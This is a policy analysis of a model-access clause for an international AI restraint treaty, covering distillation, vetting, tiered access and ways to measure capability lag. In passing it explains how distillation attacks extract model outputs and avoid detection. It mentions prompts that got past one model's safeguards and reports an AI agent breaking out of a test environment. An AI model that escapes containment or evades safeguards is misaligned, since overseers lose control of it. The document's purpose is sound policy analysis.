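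A two-part entitlement avoids the worst of these problems. Every party that accepts the cap, the hosting promise and inspection would get basic access, and a party that closed or gave up measurable capacity would get more. Basic access would cost the suppliers little and serve as insurance. The additional access would cost more, but it would go to states whose decision matters now.

Eligibility rules also have to account for changes in a state's behaviour. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that a state shut out of the chip trade could return once it complied again. This is a good template for access to AI models, because a lapse need not lead to permanent exclusion. Belfield expects the familiar complaint that such a scheme divides states unfairly, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might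 resent it. He answers China's likely objection by pointing out that export controls already shut it out of advanced chips, and certification would at least offer a way back. That argument is weaker for AI models, since most states can already buy API access without certification.

### Which side performs first

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a reading of the nuclear bargain in which restraint comes first and access to technology depends on compliance. A state with no frontier programme could accept this order because it would give up little at first. A state with a working laboratory would be taking a serious risk, because its engineers might leave for California before the supplier had answered a single request.

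If access comes before restraint, the supplier risks serving a party that never stops training. The supplier can cut off an API within minutes, so its loss is limited mainly to what the party has already extracted. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that leans this way, though only as an illustration. States would pool resources so that others could benefit from AI without full programmes of their own, and binding limits would come a stage later.

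Each side takes less risk if access is granted in stages that match the restraint given in return. Scher and colleagues provide a timetable for registering chips, starting with the largest clusters, and a drafter could tie each stage of access to it. The dates and cluster sizes in the table are theirs, and the last column is a suggestion.

| Deadline | What inspectors confirm | What the supplier state then owes |
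|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Clusters above 10,000 H100s are under watch, and training above the cap has stopped | Working accounts and a first part of the quota |
| Day 10 | Clusters above 1,000 H100s are under watch | A larger part of the quota |
| Day 100 | Clusters above 100 H100s are under watch | The full quota |
| Year 2 | Clusters down to 16 H100s are on the register | No change |

Full access should not wait for complete registration. Article V of the draft requires registration within 120 days, but according to the appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take until the second year to register, and sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the cap. The clause should also move the party to the next stage by default if the inspectors don't arrive by the deadline. Otherwise, a supplier state could delay access by delaying their visas.

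Inspection must continue after the quota is full, because a party that keeps 10,000 H100s to run models could train with them instead and reach 10^24 operations in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting such chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one.

### When the restraint ends

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke's plan has no rule on model access, and each of these outcomes needs one.

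The cap would rise in steps. A party allowed to train somewhat larger models would still be giving up building frontier models, so its access should continue as long as the treaty limits it to less than the suppliers may build. Finke also considers relaxing the limits once a joint global project exists, while still restricting everyone outside it. A party exercising restraint would then need a right to use the project's models.

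An extension should carry access with it automatically. Otherwise a supplier state could demand a higher price for its vote.

Termination is dangerous for the party because it would lose the models it relied on the same day it regained its freedom to train, with no programme of its own to fall back on. New facilities take months to build, and skilled teams take longer. Continued access on the treaty's terms for a run-off period of perhaps two years would give the party time to rebuild or find another supplier. Suppliers will fairly object that they would be serving a future competitor. Keeping some of the party's duties in force for the same period would address this objection.

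Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, and they think a halt might have to last decades. Access would therefore have to be open-ended as well. If a party agreed to indefinite restraint in return for ten years of access, its obligations would continue after the access ended.

Finke rates a fixed end date as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but as a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. A fixed date also gives developers time to prepare if they expect no renewal. In an access treaty, they could use that time to collect as much output as possible from the vetted models before losing access.

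### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. None of this requires the stronger model's weights, so a party with only API access could rebuild part of what it gave up.

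In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

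In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in a warning, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes billions of tokens (word fragments) extracted since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The warning is imprecise in places. For example, it lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that helped to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which can only be true of later versions of R1 and V3.

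Anthropic counted exchanges but did not publish a measure of the resulting gains, so the large volumes don't show how much of the companies' progress came from copying. Anthropic also says distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. The accused companies have chips and skilled engineers, and a state with neither would get much less from the same answers.

Still, a compute cap alone would catch very little of this, because it counts the compute used to train the student but not what the supplier used to train the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, and training a model with 30 billion weights on them once would take about 6 × 10^21 operations. That is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require a report.

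The clause therefore needs a separate prohibition, such as: "No party shall train a general-purpose model on the outputs of a vetted model, however obtained, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so, without the supplier's consent." The consent exception leaves room for ordinary uses of distillation. Developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a health ministry might want a small model for clinics with poor internet connections. The words "however obtained" cover resellers, which the US agencies say Chinese companies used to get around regional restrictions. The prohibition should also outlast the restraint, at least until the run-off period ends.

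Suppliers can detect some violations from their own records. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. The US agencies also look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use. But a tax office that sends a million nearly identical forms to a model will produce a similar pattern. Parties could reduce false alarms by registering their official accounts and describing large jobs in advance.

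The agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, but this would be harmful in a treaty. If a supplier did it to a hospital by mistake, nobody there would know that the answers had become worse. The clause should forbid secret degradation and require the supplier to notify the party.

Governments are only beginning to deal with distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October 2026 proposal in the US Congress. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also points out that a developer can avoid detection by buying conversations that other people have already had with a model, since the supplier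 would see only ordinary customers.

Inspectors would have a better chance of finding such conversations in the training data. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require parties to show inspectors all the data for any training run above 10^22 operations. An access treaty could apply the same rule, with a much lower threshold, to any general-purpose model trained by a party that has agreed to restraint.

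## Choosing the form of access

While a supplier runs the model itself, it can search its records for distillation and switch off the service. It can do neither once a receiving state has its own copy. The form of access therefore determines which of the clause's other promises anyone can enforce. The table starts with the form that gives the receiving state the least control.

| Form | Who sees the use | Who can alter the model | Who can copy it | Who can stop it | Main costs to the receiver |
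|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer service | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier or supplier state | Subscriptions |
| API access | Supplier, and any cloud company in between | Supplier | Supplier | The same, plus the cloud company | Payment per use; software staff |
| Reserved capacity | As for an API | Supplier | Supplier | As for an API | A standing fee, even for idle chips |
| Right to adapt | Supplier, including the training data | Receiver, within the supplier's limits | Supplier | As for an API | Specialists, data and retesting |
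| Licensed hosting | Operator; supplier if the licence allows | Operator, with the supplier's consent | Anyone who defeats the operator's security | Operator, host state, or supplier by withholding keys | Chips, power and a guarded building |
| Copy of the weights | Receiver | Receiver | Receiver | Receiver | Chips, and protection against theft |

### From a login to a copy of the weights

A consumer service is a website or app where people open their own accounts. A government could put its whole civil service on one within weeks. But the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the state has no contract of its own to invoke if the change breaks something. This form therefore suits citizens and schools better than ministries.

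Suppliers can also offer narrower access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5, a restricted model, in the background. The customer receives a patch or an alert but cannot give the model other instructions. A hospital could therefore have its software repaired by a model that can also attack software, without anyone at the hospital being able to use it for attacks.

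With API access, a ministry can build a model into its own systems, for example to sort benefit claims. It can also test each new version before switching, if the clause requires the supplier to keep the old version running for a while. Many governments would buy through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the routes to its models. The clause should cover these intermediaries, or a party could lose its service in a dispute with a company not bound by the treaty's terms.

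Reserved capacity means the supplier sets aside chips for one customer. This protects a party from slow or refused service at busy times, but the supplier still holds the weights and can stop the service just as easily.

Adapting a model can mean giving it standing instructions and local documents, which leaves the weights unchanged, or training it further, which changes them. The supplier can do the further training on its own machines with the party's data. Because such training can weaken safeguards even when the data is harmless, the supplier will want to retest the result. The party usually can't take the adapted model elsewhere, so it should at least have a right to keep its training data and test questions in case it has to adapt a different model.

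Under licensed hosting, queries can stay in the country, and the service can keep running if an international cable breaks. The supplier could deliver the weights to the operator in encrypted form and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. This requires confidential computing, which uses hardware to seal data off from the machine's operator. The supplier could then end the service by refusing to renew the key. A key that lasts a day gives the supplier nearly as much power as it would have over an API, while one that lasts a year gives the party time to find an alternative. The clause should therefore state the key's lifetime.

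The cost of security depends on who might steal the weights. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but in 2024 no company had reached even that level. Keeping out a state requires the top of the scale. A host government also controls the police, the power supply and physical access to the site, so a supplier that distrusts it would need extraordinary protection. Between close allies, the operator mainly has to keep out third parties, which is still difficult.

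A copy of the weights gives the receiver everything except future versions. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model, and 16, which cost about $500,000, would leave some memory for running it. Sixteen chips could not serve a whole country, but they would be enough to study the model, strip its safeguards or run a cyber operation. A cluster of that size would also fall just outside the monitoring that the MIRI draft requires.

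If thieves stole one party's copy, every party would face the risk, and nobody could recall the model. So a clause should generally promise copies only of models that the parties would be content to see published. Publishing those models may be simpler than arguing over who qualifies for a copy.

### What "vetted" has to mean

If a supplier state owes access only to vetted models, whoever controls the vetting also determines how much access that state must provide. The drafter has to settle who tests the models, which dangers they test for, what the receiving state learns, and whether it gets the same model the testers examined.

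The American arrangements of 2026 would be a poor basis for a treaty's definition of a safety-tested frontier model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and developers may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that big companies had read the framework, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of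 the preview. The plan would also exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published in August.

A restraining party that could not read the testing rules would have to accept a passing result on trust. It also could not tell whether a supplier state had failed a model for safety reasons or to avoid sharing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The objection is stronger for a foreign government, which cannot question the testers before its own legislature.

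Belfield instead proposes that independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, test a model before release. If the results did not show that it was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. The testers would need special access to the model and perhaps its weights, which suppliers will not give to many governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could run evaluations of Mythos at first. A joint testing body with some members chosen by the restraining parties would be a reasonable compromise. It should have a fixed deadline to either pass a model or give written reasons for failing it.

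An annex to the treaty should list the dangers to test for. Suppliers will want to test whether a model could aid cyberattacks, help someone make biological weapons, or escape human control. A receiving state has other worries, such as bad medical advice in the local language or hidden instructions that favour the supplier state. Suppliers have less reason to look for these faults, so each party needs time to run its own acceptance tests before it relies on a model.

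The annex should also have testers measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other available systems. If testers ask only whether a model can do something harmful, they will fail models that add nothing to the existing danger. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* traces the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models to prompts that got past the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of a cyberattack.

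Receiving states should see most of the safety test results, since a hospital using a model has to know where it is weak. But complete results may include working attacks, so the testers could share their methods, the scores and the model's known faults with every party and withhold the dangerous prompts.

It is harder to determine whether the receiver gets the same model, because one set of weights can support several products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos users. Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company also planned to let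 chosen biology researchers use Fable without its biology and chemistry safeguards while keeping the cyber ones. A treaty drafter could likewise list, field by field, which safeguards to lift for each class of user.

For most public services, the version with safeguards loses very little capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports a test of scientific work on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. A cyber defence team would notice the difference much more, because the safeguards block some of its daily work.

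These safeguards work only while the supplier, or an operator it trusts, runs the model. To share a copy safely, a developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, which might damage related useful skills. So a model safe enough to offer through an API may be too dangerous to hand over. The testers should approve each model for a particular form of access, and the annex should record which one.

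Approval also has to cover later changes. The Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems, and compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. But a supplier can keep changing a hosted model after delivery, while a fighter aircraft stays largely the same. To address this, the clause could read: "Each supplier state shall ensure that users in a restraining party receive the same version of a vetted model, with the same safeguards, as domestic users of the same class."

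### Project Glasswing: who got in, and who approved it

Several systems of tiered access operated in 2026. None required restraint from a state, but they show how suppliers choose among users when a model is too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April to let defenders find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Its roughly 50 initial partners, which included large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, used an early model version called Claude Mythos Preview.

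On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a Financial Times list of countries that includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes India's share as a small number of unnamed organisations.

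The choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places. It would work badly as a treaty rule, because a small country's water company will never affect 100 million people. The reported names also don't include any country in Africa or Latin America, where many of the states most interested in an access clause are. Anthropic admitted organisations, not states, so governments had no right to nominate users. A treaty needs a national contact point that can nominate them.

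The US government's role grew over the summer. Anthropic chose its own partners in April, but by June it was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with" the government, and after the suspension it needed official clearance to restart. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter first cleared Mythos 5 for a small group while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration was not approving private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can influence who gets a model without formally approving its release.

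By November Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through two application programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. The cyber programme has had three tiers since October. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations for work such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation to carry out authorised test attacks, and government teams can apply. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation to test critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for this top tier.

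A treaty body could copy much of Anthropic's procedure for granting access. Anthropic publishes the evidence it asks applicants for and aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the next, although demand has slowed decisions on the second. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for the lower one get it while they wait, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. But Specialized Access has no target date for a decision. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A national cyber agency that wanted to scan its country's hospitals would presumably need separate approval, so a treaty should treat the public bodies that such an agency protects as a single user.

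### The EU, the G7 and the American whitelist

The European Union's experience shows that a promise of access is of little use without a date. According to the German Marshall Fund, the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June, but the suspension came within days. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies such as Cisco and Dragos kept the older preview version while ENISA was shut out. The EU was still asking for access when the US government lifted its controls. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes a Commission spokesman who looked forward to "intensifying" the talks.

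ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the selected partners (Bertuzzi, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency could not use (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Dealing with two suppliers helped the EU more than Anthropic's promise did, but both are American, so one government could restrict both. ENISA was still testing Mythos 5 in September. Anthropic's October tiers include newer versions and may give the agency another route to access.

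Allied governments looked for a more general answer at the G7 summit in Evian in June. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that representatives of several member countries raised the idea of access for "trusted partners" with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The partners could have been countries or individual companies. The choice matters because a company's access would not extend to public agencies in the same country. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement. At the same summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led coalition with binding rules and structured access to advanced models.

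That coalition still lacked a political structure when the German Marshall Fund proposed a transatlantic working group in July. In September, the *Chicago Policy Review* article was still urging Washington to create a framework for allies. The framework would explain what determines a country's level of access, distinguish access to hosted models from transfers of weights, and require recipients to report incidents and limit onward transfer. The recipients' duties would fit an access treaty well, although a state would take them on in addition to its restraint.

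The United States has its own trusted partner programme, which grew out of the June executive order. Under the order, the government works with developers to select partners for early access to covered models. Companies were eager to join, but the entry criteria were unclear in September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

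Before the United States signed an access clause, a drafter would have to settle whether the domestic framework forbids sharing with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could not provide the access the treaty promises without breaking its commitments at home. The clause should require each supplier state to change any such rule before the other side's restraint begins.

### Matching the form to the purpose

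If the supplier and receiver states don't trust each other, the clause can combine API access to the best vetted model with a copy of an older or weaker model that is already safe enough to publish. The receiver could then keep basic services running on its local copy if the API stopped.

Research and defence need special treatment. Researchers often want to change a model or study its internal workings, which ordinary API access rarely permits. They could do some of this work on the supplier's premises. Armed forces are unlikely to send secret plans to a foreign company's computers, and giving some parties military capabilities through a safety treaty would alarm others. Military access probably belongs in separate agreements between allies.

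In the table, "low" trust means the supplier state suspects the receiver might copy or misuse the model. "Moderate" means the supplier would rely on inspections, and "high" means the two states already share military secrets.

| Receiver's aim | Low trust | Moderate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | API access with all safeguards, plus a copy of a publishable model | The same, with reserved capacity and a right to adapt | Licensed hosting for sensitive records; API for the rest |
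| Cyber defence | Finished patches and alerts only | API access for named defenders, with defensive functions unlocked | API access or licensed hosting, with functions for authorised test attacks |
| Research | API access with all safeguards | Adaptation on the supplier's machines; safeguards lifted in approved fields | Supervised study of the weights at a secure site |
| Defence | None under the treaty | Hosted service for unclassified work such as logistics, if the parties agree | Licensed hosting on a closed network, under a separate agreement |

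## Fixing which models are covered and how far behind they may be

The models that count as frontier change every few months. Anthropic's restricted line alone went from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 by September and 5.2 by November. If a treaty that might last five years or more promises "access to frontier models" without defining the term, a supplier state can keep offering the models it offered at signature and argue that they are still near the frontier. The state that agreed to restraint would have no date or score on which to base a complaint.

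An enforceable promise of access must specify which model inspectors will compare the supplied model with and how they will measure the gap between the two.

### Four reference points

The simplest choice is to name a model in an annex. Everyone then knows what the supplier must provide, and the receiving party can test the model before signing. This would suit the MIRI agreement, under which frontier models would hardly improve. Where suppliers keep building, the annex would soon be out of date, and nothing would oblige them to replace the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency had this problem outside any treaty. When it received Mythos 5, Anthropic already had version 5.1.

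A clause that refers to the supplier's best public model keeps up with the market, and a party can check it by looking at what ordinary customers buy. But the word "public" excludes models offered only to selected users. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* describes how Mythos Preview led a coding test and a science test while only about fifty vetted partners could use it. A supplier bound to share its best public model could have kept Mythos Preview from every restraining party. The drafter could count any model that somebody outside the company uses, but that would still leave out models the company keeps for its own staff.

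Such models exist. OpenAI has published a chart of its progress in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Suppliers will rightly object to handing over a model they have barely tested. The clause can instead require them to deliver a vetted model within a set distance of their best internal one.

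Measuring the permitted lag against the best model anywhere would protect a party whose supplier falls behind. In October 2026 this choice of reference point would have made little difference among the big American companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used capability index, just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place. But an American company can't deliver a Chinese competitor's model, and few states would make a promise that a foreign breakthrough could force them to break. The comparison works better as a trigger that allows the party to take its entitlement to another supplier if its current one drops too far behind the world's best.

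### How a supplier could keep its word while the gap grows

Suppose a treaty promises a party the best public model with no lag. The supplier used to release each model three months after its own staff began using it, and now it waits nine months. The party still always has the best public model, so it can't show a breach. Yet at the latest growth rate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the staff's model would handle tasks almost six times as long as the party's could, compared with less than twice as long under the old schedule.

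Companies have a motive to delay releasing a model that speeds up research, because it may be worth more inside the company than on sale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's assessment of this effect at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

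A delay can also have an innocent cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. A state that had agreed to restraint couldn't tell from outside whether such a delay was caution or hoarding.

A disclosure duty would help if it started well before release. Each supplier would report a model to the treaty's technical body within, say, 14 days of finishing its training or starting to use it, whichever came first. The report would give the model's test scores, who was using it and when the supplier planned to submit it for vetting. Inspectors could then see if a company had spent months using a model much stronger than any it had released.

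Developers have begun to disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of them would show how far its best internal model is ahead of the public one. But Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, who could work out the gap because their access would be comparable to that of its own risk teams.

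Deciding what the evaluators may publish is difficult. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. A treaty could similarly let the evaluators see the scores and the parties see the gap, from which a competitor could learn little about how to build the model. The evaluators would need a right to publish the gap without the supplier's consent.

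### Calendar months and the capability index

"No more than six months behind" could refer to a model's age or to its ability. Age is a bad test because a supplier could meet it by releasing a weak model today. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI. Two days later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed Ergo 177 days behind the frontier. Raschka counts the days since the best proprietary models first reached the same score. A treaty should count months this way too, so it also needs a scale of capability.

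A single test can't reliably measure how far one model is behind another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one set of tests for all models is a mistake because every benchmark is a product of its era. Mentat reports that by the time Mythos Preview scored 94.6 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, all frontier models were scoring between 91 and 95 percent. A supplier could have cited those scores as proof that its public models were nearly as good as its restricted one.

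Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in school testing, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Models that took different tests can therefore share a scale, and harder tests can be added as older ones become too easy. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch trend in which the frontier rises by about 16.6 points a year, so three months of progress is worth about four points.

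The index is not precise enough to settle close cases. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about five months of progress at the recent rate. If a party complained that a lag was two months over the limit, the other party could easily reply that the excess was within the margin of error, unless the treaty made the central estimate binding.

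The treaty's technical body should calculate the score, so that a supplier can't choose whichever version of the index favors it. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### A worked example with METR's time horizon

METR's unit, the time horizon, is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on largely software-based tasks, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

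If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that trails it by L months is L/3.6 doublings behind, so its horizon is 27 hours divided by 2^(L/3.6). The last column of the table converts the same lags into points on Epoch's index.

| Permitted lag | Divide 27 hours by | Horizon of the party's model | Index points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours | 0 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | about 15 hours | about 4 |
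| 6 months | 3.2 | about 8.5 hours | about 8 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | about 2.7 hours | about 17 |

A six-month lag would cut the longest job a party's model could complete from more than three working days to about one, and a year's lag would cut it to a morning.

These figures assume steady growth, which the record doesn't support very well. According to Epoch AI, the best index score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. With a doubling time of six months, a model a year behind would have a horizon of nearly seven hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a model only six months behind would have a horizon of 2.7 hours, the same as a year's lag gives in the table. A lag fixed in months leaves the party further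 behind in capability when progress speeds up, so the clause should also limit the lag in index points.

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the hours. Cotra reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours. It would largely cancel out of the ratio between two models if inspectors tested both on the same tasks.

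A more basic objection, made in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026), is that horizons from benchmarks are a poor guide to messy real work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds, estimates derived from index scores are 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. If he is right, a tax office would lose less from a six-month lag than the table suggests. That is a reason to keep figures in hours out of the treaty text, though a drafter can't tell from his findings how much less the office would lose.

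### Perplexity

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Testers record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess between two equally likely tokens.

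*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers use perplexity to compare their progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, built on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the post describes perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

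Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can also change the measured loss by altering how they set up training or format the evaluation. Finally, a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

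His figures support the first point. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137. A supplier required to provide "a model of equal perplexity" could therefore have delivered GPT-4o and withheld o3.

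Ivanov measured the same effect in 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their index scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that this carries over to closed models. If it does, a party whose model matched the best on perplexity could still fall about seven points further behind every year.

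Developers could also game perplexity scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable despite having infinite perplexity. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but some changes would be hard to classify. Under a cap, a developer gains by making a strong model look weak. Under an access clause, the supplier could do this to its internal model, and could also make the supplied model look strong by training it on the test text.

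Comparisons between companies need extra care. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Ivanov corrected for this difference and used only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

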